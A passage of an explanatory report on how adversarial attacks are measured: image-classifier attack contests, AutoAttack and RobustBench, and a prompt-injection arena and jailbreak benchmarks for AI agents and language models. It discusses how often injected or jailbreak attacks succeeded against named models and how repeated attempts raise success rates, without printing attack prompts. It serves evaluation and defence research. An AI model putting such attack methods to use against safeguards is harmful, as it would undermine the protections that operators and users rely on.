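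In the Adversarial Vision Challenge, attackers and defenders tuned to the same baseline models, which the organisers supplied with their weights. Two of the leading attack teams used these models as surrogates. The second-placed defence team, Wilson, included attacks built on one of the baselines in its adversarial training. This should have helped Wilson against attackers who started from the same network, but might help less against attackers who trained their own.

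Dong and colleagues switched to 15 secret models after the first stage in 2021, so that attacks could not adapt to the details of particular defences. The table gives the average success rates of the six finalists they describe, in order of their results on the known models. The last column shows how many points each team finished behind the winner, green hand, which scored 51.1 per cent in the final:

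| Team | 15 known models | 15 secret models | Points behind in the final |
|---|---|---|---|
| green hand | 52.53% | 50.93% | 0 |
| BorderLine | 52.40% | 50.69% | 0.209 |
| UM-SIAT | 52.39% | 50.65% | 0.143 |
| Kanra | 52.18% | 50.65% | 0.216 |
| S3L | 52.13% | 50.56% | 0.149 |
| BalaBala2020 | 51.89% | 50.55% | 0.217 |

All six teams did worse on the secret models, by between 1.3 and 1.7 points. The secret models may have been harder to attack, so this drop is not good evidence that the teams had tuned their attacks to the known ones. The order of the six also stayed the same, apart from a tie between UM-SIAT and Kanra. But the table includes only the six teams that did best in the final, so any team that had relied heavily on the known models would be missing from it.

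The order changed in the last stage, when the models stayed the same and the number of images rose from 1,000 to 10,000 per collection. S3L moved from fifth to third of the six. Teams could choose which two submissions to enter, so the extra images may not be the only reason for the change. First and sixth place were only 0.217 points apart, or about 326 of 150,000 image–model pairs, and fifth and sixth were one or two pairs apart. S3L found that roughly half the images were easy to attack and another 40 per cent were almost impossible, which left the teams competing over the remaining tenth.

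When the models are secret, people can't tune an attack to them by hand, but a program can still adapt while it runs. UM-SIAT's entry first ran a short test attack on each model and used the result to choose its strategy. This is legitimate and probably useful to anyone who wants an attack that works on unfamiliar models.

### Uneven effort against agents

In the agent contests, participants decide which models to attack and how hard to try, so no two models face quite the same opponents. For the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, Dziemian and colleagues gave the models different random names for each participant and in effect randomised which model appeared first. Participants could still switch freely between models and reuse attacks that had worked on one against another, and 50 participants carried out most of the attacks.

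Dziemian and colleagues nevertheless infer that success rates differed because of the models themselves, rather than the attention each received. They note that models with more attackers did not clearly do worse, and that the order of the models stayed largely stable as attempts accumulated. The number of attackers is weak support, because someone who tried twice counts the same as someone who tried thousands of times. The most skilled participants could have concentrated on a few models without much changing the number of attackers per model. If they had kept to those models throughout, the order would have been stable too.

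A better check is to run the same attacks against every model. Dziemian and colleagues did this with 2,679 attacks that had succeeded during the contest, taking at most nine for each combination of model and scenario. Of these, 2.5 per cent succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, compared with 0.5 per cent of live attempts, and 45 per cent succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 8.5 per cent of live attempts. These rates were higher than the live ones because every attack in the set had already worked on at least one model.

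Gemini was the most vulnerable model by a wide margin in the live contest, but in the replay Qwen3 VL (53 per cent) and Nova 1 Premier (51 per cent) did worse. Participants may have found something that worked on Gemini and used it repeatedly. This would raise the live success rate against it, whereas the replay set includes at most nine such attacks per scenario. Opus remained the most robust model, which supports the organisers' inference better than the number of attackers does.

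However, the replay also draws its attacks unevenly from the different models. Of these attacks, 344 came from successes against Gemini and only 44 from successes against Opus, because few attacks had ever broken Opus. The five models with the most attacks account for more than half the set. Attacks that had broken Opus also worked on each of the other models 44 to 81 per cent of the time, while those that had broken Qwen3 VL never worked on Opus.

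Opus's rate of 2.5 per cent therefore depends on how many attacks came from each source model. If each of the 13 source models had equal weight, the published ranges imply that the rate would be at least 4.8 per cent. Leaving out the 44 attacks that came from Opus itself would lower the rate to 1.7 per cent or less, because at least half of them worked again and so make up about a third or more of its roughly 67 failures. Gemini's rate would fall only from 45 to 44 per cent without its own attacks, if about half of them worked again.

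Models that were not in the contest have an advantage in the replay, since no participant had tried to break them. The organisers added Gemini 3 Pro afterwards, and 16 per cent of the attacks succeeded against it. This advantage may explain some of its lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro, though probably not most of it. Attacks succeeded more often against Kimi K2 with its step-by-step "thinking" turned off (35 per cent) than with it on (30 per cent). That result is more convincing because only the thinking version had been in the contest, so the other version had the advantage.

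A single participant can also affect the results for many models. Dziemian and colleagues found 63 successful attacks with nearly identical wording, all from one person, that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Without that person's attacks, some of those models would have looked a little safer.

### When the worst case rests on one opponent

The argument for worst-case scores is that attackers choose their methods. Someone who wants to fool TSAIL's denoiser has no reason to use an average attack if one that works 88 per cent of the time is available. The denoiser's accuracy in later white-box tests was also much closer to its worst-case score of 11.8 per cent than to its average of 95.3 per cent.

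A worst-case score can depend on a single opponent, which may be unusual or even broken. In 2017 every targeted attack had a worst-case score of zero. Kurakin and colleagues attributed this to the general weakness of targeted attacks and did not consider the score useful for them. A worthless defence could also have nearly the same effect. If it labelled every photograph "goldfish", targeted attacks would almost never produce their target label, and their worst-case scores would be close to zero however good they were.

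The objection is much stronger for attacks than for defences. An attack's poor result against one unusual defence matters only if someone might use that defence. But if one attack breaks a defence, the weakness is real no matter how many other attacks failed, and other attackers may be able to copy the method. Chance is also a poor explanation for TSAIL's low score, because with 5,000 images, sampling error would move an accuracy of 11.8 per cent by only about one point in either direction.

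Worst-case scores are still hard to compare between contests. Adding an attack can lower a defence's worst case but never raise it, so a defence that faced 145 attacks has passed a harder test than one with the same score against 20. Moraes's 53.6 per cent might have been much lower if one more good team had entered. Averaging over the five most damaging attacks would make the score depend less on one entry, but would hide how much damage the worst attack did.

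An average across attacks would be the right measure for a service whose attackers choose their tools without knowing its defence, if each attack were weighted by how often people use it. Contest entries are a poor guide to those weights because teams submit what they think will win.

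## What published evaluation standards require

Researchers who test a defence outside a contest have to choose the attacks themselves, and several groups have published advice or fixed procedures for doing so. Four publications cover most of the ground:

- Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give general advice and a checklist.
- Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, set the rules for a permanent leaderboard of image classifiers. *VanillaBench* (2026) calls it the most widely used standardised benchmark for adversarial robustness.
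- Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, define terms for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).
- MLCommons, an industry consortium, released version 0.5 of a benchmark for jailbreaks as a draft. Version 0.7, which MLCommons (2026) published in February, is a method for classifying attacks rather than a new benchmark.

None of these documents has legal force. A notice circulated at Auburn University describes the NIST report as voluntary guidance, and NIST intends it to inform later standards. The OECD's policy database still listed the report's March 2025 edition in May 2026. A blank in the table means the document sets no rule for tests on that point, even if it discusses the subject.

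| | Carlini and colleagues | Croce and colleagues (RobustBench) | Vassilev and colleagues (NIST) | MLCommons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Nine researchers | University researchers | US government agency | Industry consortium |
| Force | Advice | Conditions for joining the leaderboard | Voluntary guidance | Voluntary |
| Threat model | State the attacker's goal, knowledge and limits; assume the attacker knows the defence | White-box | Shared terms for goals, knowledge and capabilities | A user who can only send prompts |
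| Distortion | Justify the budget and plot success against it | L∞ of 8/255 or L2 of 0.5 on CIFAR-10; L∞ of 4/255 on ImageNet | | |
| Success criterion | Any attack succeeds on the input | Any attack produces a wrong label | | A judge finds the reply unacceptable |
| Computation | Enough that doubling the steps does not help | Fixed settings of a standard attack | | One message per attack (version 0.7) |
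| Adaptive attacks | Essential | Welcome; reported beside the standard result | | Version 0.5 uses publicly known attacks |

### Advice without a fixed test

Carlini and colleagues want every defence to come with a threat model, because without one nobody can say what would count as breaking it. If a defence is claimed to withstand L2 distortions up to 1.5, an attack that needs a larger distortion does not refute the claim. The attacker may know everything about the defence except a small secret, which must be easy to replace and impossible to extract by querying the model. Random numbers drawn afresh for every image can qualify, but not a fixed list of numbers added to the model's output, because an attacker could find the list by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

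Unlike contests that cap computation, Carlini and colleagues advise evaluators to keep adding steps until the success rate stops rising, then double the number once more to check. They see few realistic situations in which an attacker could compute 100 steps but not 1,000. They also note that attacks without gradients may need over 100,000 queries, a hundred times what the Adversarial Vision Challenge allowed.

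One way to check an attack is to run it with an L∞ budget of 0.5. That is enough to turn any picture into the same solid grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. If accuracy stays above chance, the attack is faulty.

Carlini and colleagues warn that the checklist's items are "neither necessary nor sufficient". A useless defence could satisfy all of them, and some of the strongest known defences do not meet every item.

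A revised version of *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018) answers the evaluation checklist item by item. Under "state a precise threat model", it lists features that the defence lacks, such as a denoiser, but omits the attacker's goals and permitted actions. It also counts two attacks as adaptive: one that the researchers designed for their model, and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which is a standard method.

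Some evaluations do not follow the list's recommendations. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) names seven that the evaluation of a defence called Sabre did not follow, including the one to try an adaptive attack. The evaluation also reported higher accuracy after 100 steps of an iterative attack than after a single-step attack, which should have prompted a search for errors. Correcting one line of code was enough to break the defence.

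### AutoAttack, step by step

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that even researchers who tried to follow the checklist could get their evaluations wrong. They blamed the lack of a procedure that works without tuning for each new defence. They proposed AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in a fixed order with the same settings for every model.

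**1. APGD with cross-entropy loss.** APGD, the self-adjusting form of projected gradient descent that also did well in AttackBench, takes 100 steps to raise the loss −log p(y | x). The step size starts at 2ε, the full width of a pixel's permitted range. APGD checks its progress after about 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99 steps. It halves the step size and returns to the best image so far if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has stalled at an unchanged step size.

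**2. APGD with a different loss.** The usual loss can fail when a model is extremely confident. Suppose its raw score is 200 for "dog" and 0 for everything else. The computer rounds the probability of "dog" to 1 and the others to 0, so the gradient vanishes. Dividing all the scores by 100 would bring the gradient back without changing any label. AutoAttack therefore maximises a ratio that such scaling cannot affect:

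−(z_y − z_t) / (z₁ − (z₃ + z₄)/2).

Here z_y is the score of the correct label, z_t is the score of a target label, and z₁, z₃ and z₄ are the highest, third-highest and fourth-highest scores. The attack takes 100 steps towards each of the nine wrong labels with the highest scores on the original image. On one CIFAR-10 network, accuracy was 81.30 per cent on unaltered images, 79.67 per cent under APGD with the usual loss, and 41.16 per cent with the new loss.

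3. **FAB** is a minimum-distortion attack. For each of nine wrong labels, it searches for the nearest image across the boundary between that label and the correct one. It succeeds if an image it finds is within the distortion budget.

4. **Square Attack** changes square patches of the image at random and keeps those that help the attack. It uses the model's scores but no gradients, so masked gradients do not stop it. It may make up to 5,000 queries.

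The four attacks run in sequence, each only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break, and the result is the share of images that survive all four. Using several attacks helps even when one is much stronger than another. Run separately against one network, the four attacks left accuracies of 69.62, 29.73, 29.10 and 66.77 per cent. Together they left 26.93 per cent, because they broke partly different images.

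Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models that give deterministic answers. For 48 of them, it found lower accuracy than the original papers had reported. The reduction exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. For the other model, the original figure was only 0.03 points lower than AutoAttack's, and the model's designers had used 180 restarts of 200 steps each to get it.

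These results show that many published evaluations were poor, but not that AutoAttack finds most adversarial examples. Croce and Hein propose it as a minimum test for new defences rather than as the ultimate attack.

### Getting onto RobustBench

RobustBench uses AutoAttack as its standard test and excludes three kinds of defence on which the result might mislead:

- Models whose gradients are generally zero, for instance because they round the input. Gradient attacks do not work on them, attacks without gradients are weaker, and the known workarounds are hard to standardise.
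- Models that use random numbers when classifying. The same image may get the right label on one run and a wrong one on the next, so accuracy under attack would need another definition.
- Models that solve an optimisation problem for each image before answering. Computing gradients through that process is difficult or very expensive.

The random resizing that came second in 2017 would therefore be ineligible. Croce and Hein had already tested AutoAttack on nine randomised defences, averaging 20 gradients at every step, and found lower accuracy than reported for every one. But Croce and colleagues concluded that averaging may not be enough. They chose to leave such defences out rather than publish accuracy figures that might be far too high, and acknowledged that this could bias the leaderboard. They promised to lift the restrictions once reliable tests exist, but their project's current software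 page still lists all three restrictions.

A new entry also needs a public paper and a copy of the trained model, which the team may share privately. The organisers run AutoAttack themselves. If a team has run AutoAttack but not supplied the model, its result can appear temporarily, marked as unverified.

Anyone may submit a result from an adaptive attack. The leaderboard lists each model's accuracy under AutoAttack alongside its "best known" accuracy. The second figure is the lowest accuracy that AutoAttack or any other evaluation has found, so an adaptive result can lower a model's standing but not raise it.

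AutoAttack also prints a warning if Square Attack lowers accuracy more than 0.2 percentage points further than the gradient attacks did. The organisers added the warning after testing a network whose designers had reported 52.4 per cent accuracy under attack. AutoAttack reduced that accuracy to 18.50 per cent, and Square Attack accounted for more than 10 points of the drop. Running Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one reduced accuracy further, to 7.40 per cent.

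The warning detects a defence that stops gradient attacks but not random search. A defence that stopped both would not set it off.

In the current list for CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 8/255, the best model has 93.68 per cent accuracy on unaltered images and 73.71 per cent under attack. The list also includes one ordinary network, with 94.78 per cent accuracy on unaltered images and zero under attack. *VanillaBench* criticises the leaderboard for including only robust models, which hides how much ordinary accuracy they lose. The criticism is slightly too strong given that network, but one network is a weak basis for comparison, and *VanillaBench* finds that the loss of accuracy is larger on harder datasets such as CIFAR-100.

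### Which parts earn their computation

*Less is More?* (Melis, Scionis and colleagues, 2025) measures what each part of AutoAttack contributes, using 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and four models, one of which has masked gradients. The table compares the masked-gradient model with an adversarially trained network under an L∞ budget of 8/255. "Passes" is the number of forward and backward passes per image, and each row adds an attack to the row above.

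| Attacks run | Adversarially trained: success | Passes | Seconds in total | Masked gradients: success | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, usual loss | 28.6% | 196 | 74 | 64.3% | 142 |
| + APGD, ratio loss | 32.2% | 1,440 | 556 | 75.6% | 629 |
| + FAB | 32.2% | 3,290 | 1,258 | 75.6% | 1,267 |
| + Square Attack | 32.2% | 6,683 | 2,449 | 86.5% | 1,818 |

These success rates probably include images that the models mislabelled without any attack. RobustBench lists what appears to be the same adversarially trained network with 67.31 per cent accuracy under attack, which means it mislabelled 32.69 per cent of images. About 7.6 percentage points of that error rate come from images it also mislabelled when they were unaltered.

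On the adversarially trained network, the two APGD attacks succeeded on every input that the full set of attacks did, using less than a quarter of the passes. Results were almost the same for the other two models without masked gradients. Melis and colleagues conclude that FAB and Square Attack are not worth the extra computation on such models. They also tested random starting points and averaging over random transformations, which changed the success rate very little and did not always raise it.

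An evaluator cannot know in advance whether a model masks its gradients, and Square Attack is the test that would reveal it. Running it on only a sample of images would take less computation. On the model with masked gradients, it broke an extra 109 images in 1,000, and the chance that 100 randomly chosen images would include none of those is about one in 100,000. A sample that small would catch severe masking, but it would usually miss an effect of 0.2 percentage points, the threshold for RobustBench's warning.

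Including FAB is harder to justify on this evidence, since it added at most two images in 1,000 on any of the four models. But four models is a small sample, and in Croce and Hein's tests FAB was the strongest single attack against several older defences, so dropping it would weaken the test for designs like those.

### The dispute over a standard attack

The main argument for a standard attack is that people otherwise choose weak ones. A team testing its own defence has good reason to stop once its attacks fail. Having someone else run a fixed attack takes the choice of attack away from the team, and the 13 large corrections show how much that choice can matter. Testing two defences with the same attack and settings also makes them comparable.

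Evaluating defences with adaptive attacks alone is difficult because designing each attack and getting the defence to run both take time. When Athalye and colleagues examined the ICLR 2018 defences, they spent five times as long rebuilding them as attacking them. Carlini and colleagues estimate that only one paper re-evaluates old defences for every ten that propose new ones. An earlier website, RobustML, relied entirely on volunteers to submit such evaluations, but according to Croce and colleagues, they submitted too few to keep it up to date.

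An attack with fixed settings, such as AutoAttack, can miss a defence's weaknesses. Its designers tuned it on defences that existed at the time, so a new design may stop it without being robust. Carlini and colleagues consider tests against non-adaptive attacks to be "of very limited utility", even when the attacks are the best available. A team could also adjust its defence until AutoAttack fails, whether or not it intends to cheat. If it tries 50 variants and publishes the one with the highest score, it has selected partly for resistance to AutoAttack's four component attacks.

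Testing every model with the same attack can still produce a wrong ranking, because each score is only an upper limit on a model's robustness and may exceed the true value by a different amount for each model. Suppose AutoAttack leaves model A with 60 per cent accuracy and model B with 57, while the best possible attack would leave them with 50 and 55. The leaderboard then puts A first although B is more robust.

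Croce and colleagues reply that their restrictions exclude the designs most likely to mislead AutoAttack, and that the warning and the "best known" column address much of the remaining problem. They have since moderated their claim. On an early version of the RobustBench website, they wrote that evaluators could estimate robustness accurately "without adaptive attacks", given the restrictions, but on the current software page they write "mostly without".

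The disagreement is therefore about how far a better attack would usually lower an eligible model's score. For the three leading models on the 2021 leaderboard, adding another attack lowered accuracy by at most 0.06 percentage points. This is reassuring but weak evidence, because the added attack was also general-purpose rather than adapted to those models. For the network that led to the warning, accuracy was 11.1 percentage points lower under a simple adaptive attack than under AutoAttack.

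I think this supports using AutoAttack to compare variants of adversarial training, which most of the leading entries were when Croce and colleagues analysed them. It gives much weaker support for using AutoAttack on defences that work in a new way, where people most need a reliable test.

Updating the attack could help with both objections. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) uses a program to choose the combination of attacks, with AutoAttack's components as building blocks. RobustBench's organisers say they would adopt a new attack that consistently does better with a similar amount of computation. They hold copies of most of the models, so they could rerun the old entries and keep the scores comparable, but any replacement would also be a fixed target.

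### What carries over to language models

No single automated attack serves as a standard test for language models, as AutoAttack does for image classifiers. Nasr and colleagues broke 12 defences but had to choose among four families of attack to do it, and human attackers did better than their automated search.

MLCommons instead uses a collection of publicly known attacks. Version 0.5 measures the "Resilience Gap":

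gap = share of acceptable replies without attacks − share of acceptable replies under attack.

The MLCommons white paper specifies the same judges and the same five grades for both halves of the evaluation, so a change of judge cannot produce the gap between them. This follows the same logic as reporting accuracy on unaltered images beside accuracy under attack.

The gap between a model's normal performance and its performance under attack should not be used alone to rank models. For example, one model might give acceptable replies 99 per cent of the time normally and 85 per cent under attack, while another gives them 60 and 55 per cent of the time. The second has the smaller gap, 5 points against 14, but gives unacceptable replies three times as often under attack. MLCommons avoids this problem by also grading performance under attack. In its published results for 39 systems, none received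 a grade above "Good" for resisting attacks, and 35 received a lower grade for this than for ordinary safety. MLCommons withheld the systems' names, so outsiders cannot repeat the tests or use the results to choose a model.

Version 0.7 sorts attacks by how they work and puts each in exactly one category, so that evaluators can show which methods a test covers. MLCommons also recommends measuring the judge's accuracy separately for each family of attack, because a judge can be accurate on average and still regularly misjudge the results of one method. Classifying known methods makes a test easier to repeat but does not make it adaptive, since a developer could train a model on every public attack in every category and still leave it vulnerable to a new one.

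Both versions also leave out much of what attackers can achieve through repeated attempts. Version 0.7 covers single messages, and Conley and Chang argue that benchmarks of this kind systematically understate the risk from attackers who keep trying. They suggest that developers publish success rates for each family of attack with every release, and withhold a release if it resists the most effective attacks less well than the previous one. Cisco sells AI security products and so benefits from demand for more testing, but independent figures on repeated attempts support their argument.

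The doubling test from 2019 also works well for language models. An evaluator can double the number of attempts and see whether more attacks succeed. By that standard, many published success rates were measured with too few attempts. The success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, was several times higher with 15 attempts than with one.

Evaluations can also report what an attack costs instead of fixing the number of attempts. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes a ranking by the research organisation FAR.AI, which tested four leading models under identical conditions and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to get each one to help reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks.

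A "best known" column would be useful for language models too, but harder to maintain. RobustBench can keep a copy of an image classifier and attack it again years later, but the company behind a closed language model can change the model or its filters at any time. Each entry would therefore need a date and a version, and it might no longer be possible to check an old success.
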